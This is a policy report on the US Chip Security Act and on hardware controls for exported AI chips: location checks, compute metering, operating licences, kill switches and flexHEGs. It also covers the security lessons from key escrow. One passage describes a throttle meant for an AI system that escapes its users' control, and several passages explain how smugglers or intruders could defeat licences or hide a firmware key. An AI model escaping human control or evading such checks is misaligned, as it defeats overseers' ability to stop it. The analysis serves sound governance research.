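Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the US Congress on 8 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version a week later. The bill has changed considerably since then. The most recent full version is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he filed on 28 June 2026 to add the bill to the annual defence bill.

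| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | None required | Commerce reports to Congress within 210 days and proposes a rule within 270 |
| Main deadline | 180 days | One year |
| What the mechanism must do | Implement location verification | Allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Permitted methods | Not listed | Include audits, company statements and pings |
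| Further mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Kill switches | No clause | A clause that the Act does not direct Commerce to require one |

All the deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law. Under the 2026 text, the Commerce Department would first assess the available methods, their costs and their feasibility. Its final requirements would have to be consistent with its recommendations, and could differ between regions and companies. They would cover exported chips designed or marketed for AI data centres, but not chips inside the United States.

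The list of permitted methods first appeared in a July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act*. One option is a periodic audit or inventory at the approved site. Another is a periodic statement from a company that it can account for all its chips. The 2026 text calls this an "attestation", but it is the company's word, not a signature from the chip. The company must be American or one that Commerce considers reliable, and it must also show that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This option would therefore suit an American cloud provider running its own data centre abroad. Another option is ping-based verification. The July draft also allowed any other mechanism that Commerce found could verify a location with significant confidence.

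So the Act could become law without requiring location checks on every exported chip, and Commerce would decide how much to rely on them. This fits CSET's advice to begin flexibly, but the bill's list is looser than CSET's. Of the methods CSET reviewed, inventory tools are the closest to a company statement, and they failed CSET's security test.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the "periodic" audits in the Act's text need not be random or unannounced, so an owner might have time to move evidence before the inspectors arrive. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that Commerce need not keep a record of each chip's location and user. CSET's centralised system is based on that record, and without one an inspector or server may not know which chips to look for.

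The original bill gave critics more reason to worry about kill switches than the current one does. The May 2025 text would have required Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips and ways to verify what work a chip was doing. Commerce would then have had to require any additional mechanism it judged appropriate. These provisions could have led to chips being disabled remotely or having their workloads monitored.

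The June 2026 text drops both items from the study. It also states that the section does not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area. The section also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

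The protection for cybersecurity became slightly weaker between versions. The July 2025 draft ruled out directing Commerce to require mechanisms that "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, while the June 2026 version rules out only those that "meaningfully undermine" it. This lets Commerce accept some added risk, which is realistic because almost any new function adds a little.

The reporting rules also changed. Originally, licensed exporters had to tell BIS if they obtained credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands without permission or been tampered with. The March 2026 committee version, which Rehman quotes, required a rule under which BIS would learn whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination. In the June text, the rule "may" include this requirement. Both versions allow reasonable time to repair a faulty mechanism. Under the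 later versions, a chip's unexplained failure to respond could therefore trigger a report, even without credible information that something was wrong.

The June text also lets Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if Commerce's other export powers cannot deal with competition from foreign chips that lack such mechanisms. Commerce would have to notify Congress at least 30 days beforehand and provide a quantitative analysis. It could also recommend looser export rules for chips that have a security mechanism.

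### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. In November, Newsroom America listed the Chip Security Act as one of three chip-security bills that senators might include in their version of the defence bill.

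Attaching the Act to the defence bill greatly improves its chances of passing, because Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year. It also leaves less opportunity to examine the details, and R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that this route is hindering debate.

On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in the defence package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, reports that this was the first time he had done so. The group very probably includes the Chip Security Act, which was not yet law. If the Act passes in December with the June deadlines intact, exporters will have to comply by December 2027. Commerce would have until late 2028 to finish its first study of stronger mechanisms, and up to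 two more years to require them.

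## How could a chip report or limit its work, or be switched off remotely?

Besides location checks, a regulator would need compute metering to know how much computing a chip does, or remote disablement to stop it. Current AI chips contain many of the parts for both, but engineers designed them to serve the chip's owner, and a regulator would need them to work even against the owner's wishes.

### What a chip can count

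According to a RAND analysis summarised in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Nvidia's H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and power consumption. It also measures traffic over NVLink, which connects it to neighbouring GPUs, and PCIe, which connects it to the rest of the server. Engineers use such counters to find out why a program runs slowly.

Older chips provide simpler readings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings available on every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Taking the readings once a second did not measurably slow the chip. Their classifier, built from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, told AI training from other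 work with 98.2% accuracy, without access to the code or data being processed.

The classifier also mislabelled about 3% of the other work as training. In a data centre that runs 10,000 ordinary jobs a day, that would be about 300 false alarms a day. A regulator could set a stricter threshold, but would then miss more real training.

These results assume that the owner cannot change the readings or send the monitor fake ones, and Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that preventing this would require extra hardware protection. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) instead assumes that the owner may have modified the GPU. It proposes inferring the chip's activity from timing and memory measurements that do not depend on trusted firmware or Nvidia's own counters.

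Even a reading that nobody has tampered with may be too imprecise for a legal limit. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that Nvidia's documentation gives an accuracy of plus or minus 5% for power readings on two old GPU generations, and no accuracy figure for the total-energy counter on the A100's generation.

Another approach is to measure a chip's activity from outside. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a sensor coil to record 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU. A model fitted only to recordings of permitted work, which was idling and inference (running a finished AI system), flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training. The weak point is that the operator could secretly train while the regulator makes the reference recording, and the monitor may then treat training as normal and never flag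 it.

### From a counter to a signed report

A chip has to sign its measurements for them to be useful to someone far away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a procedure in which the chip shares its public key before any measurement begins, then signs its measurements with the private key. Ideally, this happens inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that the owner's other software cannot read or alter.

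A report that a regulator could rely on would need at least:

- the chip's identity;
- the readings and the period they cover;
- a fingerprint of the firmware that did the counting;
- a fresh number from the regulator, so that the owner cannot submit an old report again.

None of this includes the customer's code, data or AI model.

The regulator also has to decide what to count. An A100 can perform at most 19.5 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, but 624 trillion on 8-bit integers, so a total operation count means little unless the report also gives the number format. Clock cycles are easier to count and harder to dispute, but they also accumulate while a chip waits for data, so they measure running time better than computation.

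### Why one chip's count is not enough

Suppose a government wants to know about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a US executive order that was in force from 2023 to January 2025. An A100 chip can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format common in AI training. At that speed, one chip would take about 10,000 years to reach the threshold, while 100,000 chips would take about 37 days.

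In that run, each chip's report would show about 10²¹ operations. A chip that spent the same 37 days answering customers' questions at full speed would report the same number. With a classifier, the regulator might learn that a chip was training a model, but not whether it was one of 100,000 chips working on the same model or one of eight in a university laboratory.

The regulator therefore needs to know which chips worked together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests encrypting the traffic between chips, so that only chips with the right keys can join a cluster. Whoever hands out the keys would know which chips were in the cluster and could limit its size. The H100 already has hardware to encrypt its PCIe traffic, but doing the same for NVLink would probably require new circuits.

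Metering a training run is harder when a developer divides the work among several sites. In an example from RAND, someone could present the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² each. Each cloud company would see only one or a few of these jobs, so the companies would have to share information to detect the full training run. Methods for training over ordinary internet connections are also improving, which makes a cluster's boundary harder to define. Metering is probably most useful where the owner has declared all the chips and a regulator wants to check their total computation.

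### How an operating licence works

An operating licence combines a meter with a limit. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) compares it to the product key that unlocks a piece of commercial software, except that the owner has to keep renewing it. In one common version, there are five steps:

1. The chip generates a fresh random value, called a nonce, which the owner sends to the licensing authority.
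2. If the authority approves, it signs a message that contains the nonce and an allowance, either a period of time or an amount of work.
3. The owner loads this licence onto the chip. The chip verifies the signature with the authority's public key and checks that the nonce matches the one it generated.
4. The chip adds the allowance to its meter and runs normally, counting down as it goes.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another licence.

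The nonce prevents the owner from reusing a licence. After accepting a licence, the chip generates a new nonce, so the old licence no longer matches. With 128-bit nonces, even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

A chip needs only a counter to enforce a licence for a set amount of work, but to enforce one for a set period it needs a clock that the owner cannot set back. In both cases, the owner can carry the messages to and from the chip on a storage device. The chip never has to connect to the internet, so researchers often call the scheme offline licensing.

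Slowing a chip is a milder penalty than stopping it, though perhaps only slightly. RAND's version would reduce an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its normal performance, so a day's work would take more than three months. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) tested gentler limits in a simulator of Nvidia's A100. The method restricts the chip's memory system but not its arithmetic circuits. Cutting the capacity of the L2 cache, a fast on-chip memory, to an eighth slowed the reading of a prompt by 80% but hardly affected the writing of the answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed the writing but hardly affected the reading. The method needs very little extra circuitry, fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage elements, but nobody can add it to an existing chip.

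### Licences and shutdown commands

A chip that obeys a shutdown command runs until it receives a signed instruction to stop. This is simpler than licensing, and it takes effect immediately if the chip is connected. But a smuggler can disconnect the chip so that no instruction reaches it. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) therefore rejects the command in favour of a deadman's switch, which stops a machine when its operator stops signalling. Disconnecting a licensed chip does not help the smuggler, because its allowance still runs out.

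Refusing to renew a licence stops a chip only when its current allowance runs out. If a chip has a month's allowance left when its owner is caught smuggling, it can work for another month. Shorter licences let the authority stop a chip sooner, but they leave an honest owner less time to sort out a late renewal.

If the authority does nothing, every chip keeps working under a command system but eventually stops under a licensing system, so an outage at a licensing authority could stop lawful users' chips. Licensing also requires the authority to make repeated decisions about each chip, which gives it regular occasions to ask the owner questions.

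The throttle that Ma and colleagues designed is closer to a command. It is meant for an AI system that escapes its users' control. A signal from outside, or perhaps a detector on the chip, would trigger the slowdown. An outside signal would have to get past an adversary trying to block it.

A government can also order a company to shut down an AI system, which requires no special hardware. In *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, James (2026) describes a US bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI models that cost at least $100 million to train to be throttled or fully shut down, with fines of up to $20 million a day. That might work well against an American developer, but a fine is unlikely to deter a smuggler who has already broken the law.

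### Licensing through existing firmware

The quickest design uses security features that some chips already have. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposes a firmware update that would make a chip refuse to compute without a licence. The chip would need three things:

- a check that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature;
- protection against reinstalling older firmware that lacks the licensing function;
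- a small memory that the owner cannot rewrite.

Nvidia's product documentation suggests that the H100 has all three.

Petrie's example licence is for one chip, has its own serial number and allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last about eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second. The chip checks that the licence is for it, that the signature is genuine, that the allowance is plausible, and that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before. The rising serial numbers replace the nonce, although a chip without secure memory could use nonces instead.

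The small memory could severely limit how many licences a chip can use. A chip can record each used licence by permanently blowing a tiny fuse, but Petrie estimates that only tens or hundreds of fuses may be free. With 100 fuses and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last an average of about 18 days. The chip also loses any unused allowance when powered off, so every restart would use up another fuse.

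A regulator would sign the licences, and the manufacturer would sign the firmware. Petrie thinks manufacturers should not decide who gets a licence, because refusing their own customers would be bad for business. But the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer could still change who issues licences by releasing an update.

Very little data has to leave the chip. The owner could e-mail a list of chip identifiers to the regulator, which might also ask about the owner, the location and the purpose. The regulator could demand signed evidence that the chip had used its earlier licences, to discourage owners from stockpiling licences.

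Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version about six. As a precedent, he pointed to the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021. Those were probably harder to build because the chip had to recognise a particular kind of work. The paper presents a design but reports no working version, and Petrie acknowledged that the design would be vulnerable to physical attacks.

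### Thousands of small off-switches

In 2025, Petrie proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip to try to remove the single point of failure. Each block would have its own random number generator, signature checker and allowance, and would control something simple but essential, such as an addition circuit or a switch that sends data left or right. If a block's allowance ran out, the part it controls would stop working and the chip would produce wrong results. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

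This would require a new generation of chips, but not much space on them. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says 40,000 would be tight once designers add protection against attackers who measure the circuit or disturb its voltage. That seems a fair criticism, but even if each block were twice as large, the 10,000 blocks would use only 1% of the transistors.

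The authority's public key would be wired permanently into each block, so nobody could replace it if the authority lost control of the matching private key. The main design stores no secret on the chip, so an attacker who took the chip apart would find nothing they could use to sign a licence. By comparison, every Clipper chip contained two secret keys.

Each chip has to send out only nonces and receive only licences, but there would be a great many of both. Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences per block per day, which comes to 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Computers can handle this, but the signing keys would be in constant use, whereas Clipper's escrow agents could lock their key components in safes until someone produced a court order.

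The blocks could use standard circuits, but the proposal is only a design. Petrie does not report making or simulating a chip that uses it.

### The flexHEG

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, puts the controls in a separate processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-resistant enclosure that holds one or more AI chips and a "guarantee processor". Everything that enters or leaves an AI chip passes through this processor, which can inspect, encrypt, sign or block it. In a similar, earlier proposal, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), the AI chip cannot load instructions until they have gone through the second processor.

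A flexHEG can count work across a cluster of chips. Each chip's guarantee processor can record that chip's work and exchange signed records with the others. Together, the processors can produce a single statement, for example that training a certain model took fewer than a given number of operations. The regulator receives that statement without seeing the model, the data or the exact count.

The guarantee processor also needs a way to check whether the AI chip is reporting its work correctly. Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that it could repeat a small sample of the calculations. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 similar processing units, so a guarantee processor with about 1/192 of the chip's computing power could check one unit's work at a time.

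Manufacturers could build the guarantee processor into the AI chip or onto its circuit board. Alternatively, a data centre could replace the network interface controller, the component that connects the AI chip to the wider network, with one that contains the guarantee processor. This option is attractive because traffic between servers already passes through the controller, and other companies can make their own versions of it. Under the proposal, the guarantee processor's design would also be public so that suspicious users could inspect it.

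"Flexible" means that the people in charge can change the rules after installation. Those people might be the chip's owner, a regulator or several governments acting together. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the processor could require a firmware update every three months or so and block the chip if none arrived, which would in effect be an operating licence. Whoever signed the updates could then stop the chips by withholding the next one, even if the rules contained no kill switch.

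Physical tampering would trigger a mechanism that erases the chip's secret keys and, in some versions, permanently destroys the chip. The designers keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Parts of this system exist, but nobody has yet demonstrated the whole system on a large cluster. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed power measurements. IBM and another company sell security processors in enclosures that meet the highest level of a US government standard, but those enclosures do not have to release nearly as much heat as an AI chip produces.

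Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, but their estimates make that unrealistic for a built-in version. They expected changing the leading chip designs to take one to four years, and the new chips to take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in advanced AI development. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the process would end between mid-2030 and late 2034. This delay is the main reason to consider versions that data centres could add to existing machines.

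### How ready each mechanism is

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates each for readiness on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means a production system or working prototype exists. "Near-term" means the remaining work is engineering. "Requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means there is no clear way to build it.

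| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Location checks in software | Near-term |
| Classifying workloads | Currently deployable with cooperative users; near-term against evasive ones |
| On-chip compute metering | Requires R&D |
| Licensing by signed certificate | Near-term using existing commercial security; requires R&D against determined attackers |
| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D |
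| Remote disablement | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |
| flexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Legal licensing of large training runs | Currently deployable for reporting; requires R&D for enforcement by hardware |

Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work, so they may miss anything that chip companies have built privately. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. The split rating for signed licences helps explain why Petrie's estimate of three to six months is so much shorter than CNAS's of 18 months to four years. Petrie estimated the time to write the firmware, while CNAS included the work of protecting the hardware from its owner.

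Intel On Demand, a commercial precedent, requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain functions of a processor they already have. It shows that a company can sell hardware with this kind of lock, but not that the lock would hold against a government or a well-funded smuggling ring.

Ansari suggests metering with the chips' existing counters where companies cooperate, and with an enclosed guarantee processor for international agreements. The counters are the cheapest option but also the easiest to falsify, because owners can reach them through the firmware. A guarantee processor is easier to protect, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published a measurement of how much it would slow the chip's communication. This division seems sensible, but it leaves a gap for export controls, where the owner may be hostile and the need is immediate.

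### What the authority would know and do

| Mechanism | What the authority learns | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | The content of a suspect's calls, once it has the unit key | Listen, but not disconnect the phone |
| Location verification | The chip's greatest possible distance from a server | Investigate a chip that may be in the wrong place |
| Compute metering | How much work a chip did, and perhaps what kind | Compare the total with a reporting threshold or limit |
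| Operating licence | Which chips need renewal and roughly how much they run | Stop or slow a chip by refusing to renew |
| Shutdown command | Nothing, unless the chip sends a confirmation | Stop or slow a connected chip immediately |
| flexHEG | Whatever signed statements its rules require | Block any work that its rules forbid |

Metering is the closest of these to Clipper, because it is meant to give an authority information about what someone is doing. But the information is much less intimate. A wiretap could reveal everything two people said, while a usage report might reveal that a company had started a large training run. Competitors would pay to know that, so the report still needs protection.

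Remote disablement has no real equivalent in Clipper. Officials could use an escrowed key to decrypt a call, but not to disable the phone. They also first had to get a court order and collect key components from two agencies. Under a licensing scheme, the authority would always be able to disable any chip simply by not sending its next licence.

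## Would these mechanisms make lawful owners less secure?

An authority that can disable a chip has to prevent everyone else from doing so. Even if it never misuses the power itself, it could lose a key, approve faulty code or break down, any of which would harm lawful owners. Security engineers identified most of these dangers while arguing against exceptional access. But they worried mainly about secrets that decrypt messages, and most chip controls rely on signatures.

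### The case against exceptional access

The standard technical critique is *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1998), which eleven cryptographers and security engineers, including Blaze, published in 1997 and revised a year later. It attributes the dangers to the kind of access governments wanted, regardless of how a system was designed. Officials wanted access to nearly all encrypted data within two hours, at any time of day, without the user's knowledge. The report does not assess how much such access would help the police.

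To meet those demands, someone has to keep a large collection of keys within easy reach for years. A thief who broke in could read the data of every customer whose keys were there. Splitting each key among several agents makes theft harder, but it at least doubles the agents' costs, and somebody still has to assemble the whole key for the police. A business that only wants a spare key to its own files can leave one in a bank's safe deposit box, but the two-hour deadline for giving police access rules out that kind of storage.

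Exceptional access also conflicts with forward secrecy, the practice of making a new key for each conversation and destroying it afterwards. If someone records an encrypted call and steals the phones a year later, the phones no longer contain anything that can decrypt it. Exceptional access requires keeping some way to decrypt the call.

In 2015, when internet companies were rapidly adopting forward secrecy, the same eleven experts returned to the subject with four others. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) found that every known form of third-party escrow was incompatible with forward secrecy. If the police have a key that can read the past year's messages, anyone who steals it can read them too. Newer systems also often use the same temporary key to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has altered it, so a thief with an escrowed copy could forge messages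 as well as read them.

Complexity adds risks that are harder to specify. Before releasing a key, an escrow agent would have to check the officer's identity, the court order, the target and the dates. The United States alone had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies that might request keys. Each check needs software and staff, and a mistake could send a key to the wrong person. There is some direct evidence of such risks. Abelson and colleagues reported in 2015 that the NSA had tested telephone switches designed to allow lawful wiretaps and found security problems in every one submitted.

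The critics could not quantify the risk. Blaze told the National Academies workshop in 2016 that engineers cannot measure well how secure a system is. The two reports show convincingly that access adds ways for a system to fail, but they do not show how often those failures would harm someone.

### The case for trying again

Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at the same workshop, agreed that exceptional access makes a system less secure but thought the loss could be small. He proposed dividing each key among several escrow agents and requiring a minimum number of them to cooperate to recover it. With five agents and a minimum of three, a thief who broke into two could not recover the key. Lampson also suggested keeping the encrypted copy of the key on the phone, so that a thief would need the phone too. The system could still fail, but Lampson considered the added risk minor compared with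 the security problems computers already have.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, replied that the agents would almost certainly run some of the same software, so a single flaw could expose several of them. Brian LaMacchia, a cryptographer at Microsoft, said that engineers want to keep their most valuable keys offline, but this system would probably have to be online. US courts reported 3,554 wiretaps in 2014, or about one every two and a half hours, so it would be impractical for the agents to meet in a locked room for each one.

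Varia (2018) argues in *A Roadmap for Exceptional Access Research* that researchers should keep looking for safer designs because the alternatives are also bad. More than half of the world's population already lives under laws requiring that encrypted data be recoverable, and the systems used there may allow more surveillance with less accountability than a well-designed system would. Police can also hack into devices, but that gives governments a reason to leave software flaws unfixed. Varia suggests combining protections from several designs, such as requiring approval by more than one institution and enough computation per request to make mass surveillance too expensive.

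Varia concedes, however, that every existing proposal would create a systemic risk if deployed. That supports more research, but it does not refute the critics' judgment of current designs.

### What happened to real access systems

The clearest case comes from Greece, where intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network, including the prime minister's, between August 2004 and March 2005 (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007, *The Athens Affair*). They used a function in Vodafone's telephone switches, made by the Swedish company Ericsson, that could copy a suspect's calls to a police line. The function had arrived with a software upgrade in early 2003, but Vodafone had not bought the companion program for entering and recording lawful requests and tracking the function's use.

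The intruders altered 29 blocks of the switches' software so they could run the wiretap function directly and send copies of the calls to their own phones. An auditor would normally have compared the active taps with the requests on file, but Vodafone had no such file, and the intruders also kept their taps off the switch's official list. In January 2005, an update to their code accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving, which exposed the intrusion. Investigators had still not identified the intruders by 2007.

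The Vodafone case is worrying for chips because the company was not using the function. Even if a chip maker promised never to use a built-in shutdown function, an intruder could still find it and switch it on.

The second case involves random numbers, which encryption programs need to make keys. Anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2008 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, adopted an NSA-designed generator called Dual EC in devices that encrypt company traffic. Dual EC uses a public constant called Q. Whoever chooses Q can arrange to know a matching secret number. With that number and a short sample of the generator's output, they can predict everything it produces next.

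Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues examined dozens of versions of Juniper's software for *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* and found that somebody had replaced Q in 2012. Juniper unknowingly distributed the altered software to its customers for about three years, until it announced in December 2015 that it had discovered the tampering. The researchers confirmed the danger by putting their own Q into a Juniper device and decrypting its connections. Customers could not have detected the swap by testing the generator, because its output still looked random.

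Juniper has never explained how it chose its original Q, and nobody has shown that anyone held the matching secret, so this is not a proven case of an intruder capturing official access. But the design worked like an escrow system with a single key, and the intruder took it over without stealing that key. The intruder only had to change a few constants because the rest of the mechanism was already in place.

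The evidence from the United States is less clear. Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, broke into several American telephone companies. The FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said in a joint statement in November 2024 that Chinese hackers had stolen call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information subject to court-ordered requests. TechTarget connects this with an earlier *Wall Street Journal* report that Salt Typhoon may have reached the systems the companies use to handle such requests.

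The official statement does not say that the hackers got in through a wiretap system, and the networks had other weaknesses. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the government had been warned of a "perilous" situation in the national networks. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the companies, adopted safeguards after the intrusions but later rolled them back, according to *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A control built into a chip may likewise outlast the rules that protect it.

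### What a thief could do with each key

Clipper's escrow agents had to guard a secret for every phone, but most chip controls need far fewer secrets. A server that checks signatures holds only public keys, so a thief who copied them all could not impersonate any chip. A licensing authority could operate with only one private key.

Abelson and colleagues drew much the same distinction in 1998, when they compared escrow agents with certification authorities, the organisations that vouch for who owns which public key. A thief who stole a certification authority's private key could forge certificates but would not directly learn any user's secrets, whereas one who stole an escrow agent's keys might expose every customer's secrets.

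| Stolen secret | What the thief could do | What replacing it would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Escrowed Clipper keys | Decrypt the owners' calls, including old recordings | Protect future calls only |
| One chip's attestation key | Impersonate that chip, for example in a location check | Stop the impersonation once servers reject the old key |
| Licence-signing key | Forge licences that keep chips running | Block new forgeries on chips that accept the replacement |
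| Shutdown-command key | Stop or slow connected chips, including lawful ones | Prevent further shutdowns, but not recover lost work |
| Firmware-signing key | Sign malicious firmware that chips would accept | Block new malicious updates, but not clean infected chips |

An eavesdropper who has saved years of encrypted calls can decrypt them after stealing the escrowed keys, and no later repair will make those calls secret again.

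A stolen licence-signing key mostly harms the authority. Smugglers could run their chips indefinitely, but the thief could not read anyone's data, and lawful chips would keep working. Designers should guard against one exception. Petrie's 2024 firmware design relies on rising serial numbers, so if a thief loaded a forged licence with the highest possible number onto a lawful owner's chip, the chip would refuse every genuine licence afterwards. Limiting how far the number can jump would make this attack much harder.

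A stolen shutdown key is far more dangerous to lawful owners. The thief could sign a shutdown command for every chip within reach, halting computing at hospitals and banks along with everyone else's. The authority could reduce the danger by making chips wait a day before carrying out a shutdown command and warning their owners during the delay. The delay would also give smugglers time to disconnect their chips, but careful ones would already have done so.

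Misuse of a signing key is at least easier to notice than misuse of a decryption key. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, another participant in the National Academies workshop, pointed out that a forged signature has to reach its victim, who can keep a copy as evidence, whereas a thief can use a stolen decryption key in secret. A data centre that recorded every shutdown command could show investigators the false ones. Forged licences are harder to detect because they go to smugglers, who have no reason to report them.

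Splitting a key among several holders also works better for signing than for wiretaps. The internet's domain name system protects its most important signing key this way, and the people who hold the parts have to meet in person. Such meetings would be impractical for thousands of urgent wiretaps a year, but a licensing authority could keep its main key offline and use it only a few times a year to approve working keys that soon expire. A thief who stole a working key would have only a short time to use it.

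### The keys that vendors already hold

Chip owners already face a similar risk. Nvidia signs the H100's firmware, so it has to protect the signing key whether or not any government demands controls. Someone who stole that key could sign firmware that halts a chip or perhaps copies the data it processes. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues noted that two malicious programs, Stuxnet and Duqu 2, had relied on code-signing keys issued to legitimate companies. The thief would still have to get the firmware onto the chip, usually by breaking into the owner's computers.

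Chip owners already trust the vendor with a great deal, but they can usually postpone an update they distrust or try it on a few machines first. The compulsory regular updates that flexHEG's designers suggest would remove much of that protection. If an intruder slipped a change into the official release, as happened at Juniper, every owner would have to install it or lose the use of their chips.

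An intruder in the vendor's source code might also tamper with the licensing function. Replacing the authority's public key would attract attention quickly, because chips would start to reject genuine licences. Adding a second public key would be much harder to spot, because genuine licences would still work, and it would let the intruder issue others. If the chips also obey shutdown commands, a key added this way would give the intruder a hidden way to shut them down.

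Location checks and simple licences do not need access to the owner's data, but some other controls put more of the owner's information at risk. A regulator that keeps usage reports from metered chips would build up a history of each company's work, and if a thief copied it, the leak could not be undone. The regulator could limit the damage by deleting reports once it had checked them. A flexHEG carries a greater risk because its guarantee processor can inspect everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. A flaw in that processor could expose a customer's model or data directly, so much of the original objection to Clipper applies here too.

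The danger to lawful owners varies greatly between mechanisms. A location check that only signs a random number adds very little danger. Nvidia's warning about kill switches is sound where chips accept remote commands, but Clipper is a poor precedent for it because Clipper could not disable a phone.

### When the licensing system breaks down

The harm from an outage at a licensing authority depends on when owners renew their licences. Suppose 100,000 chips hold 30-day licences that expire evenly through the month, and owners renew them only at expiry. About 3,333 chips need a new licence each day, so if the authority's system fails for three days, about 10,000 chips stop. Each is idle for between a few minutes and nearly three days, depending on when its licence expired. If the authority clears the backlog as soon as the system recovers, the total loss is about 15,000 days of chip time.

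That is only 0.5% of the month's computing, but the disruption could be much greater. AI training often spreads one job over many chips that have to wait for one another. If a job uses eight chips with unrelated expiry dates, and each has a one-in-ten chance of stopping, the chance that at least one stops is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. With 100 chips, it is almost certain that at least one will stop. The operator would need spare chips with valid licences to keep the job running.

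Renewing earlier prevents the loss. If owners renew when seven days remain, and the chip adds the new 30 days to what is left, every chip can run through a three-day failure. An attacker would have to overload the authority's servers for more than a week to stop any chips. A ten-day failure would still stop about 10,000. But renewing earlier also lets a smuggler who has just renewed keep using the chips for 37 days after the authority cuts them off, instead of 30.

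Petrie's firmware design would need a further precaution, because a chip loses its unused allowance when it powers off. If a data centre lost electricity while the licensing system was down, its chips could not restart without new licences, even if the owner had just renewed the old ones. Owners could keep spare licences for emergencies, but the design is meant to discourage stockpiling, because smugglers could do it too.

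Requiring several signatures on each licence protects against theft but can make breakdowns more common. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies an unresponsive signatory as an unsolved problem for schemes in which several parties approve a training run. Suppose five offices sign licences, and each is down 1% of the time. If all five must sign, the system is unavailable 4.9% of the time, or about 18 days a year. If any three are enough, it is unavailable for about five minutes a year. Both figures assume that the offices fail independently. Green's objection to Lampson applies here too, because offices that run the same software may all fail on the same day.

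Location checks would create the same problem only if a rule disabled any chip whose location a server could not confirm.

### Flaws that AI systems can find

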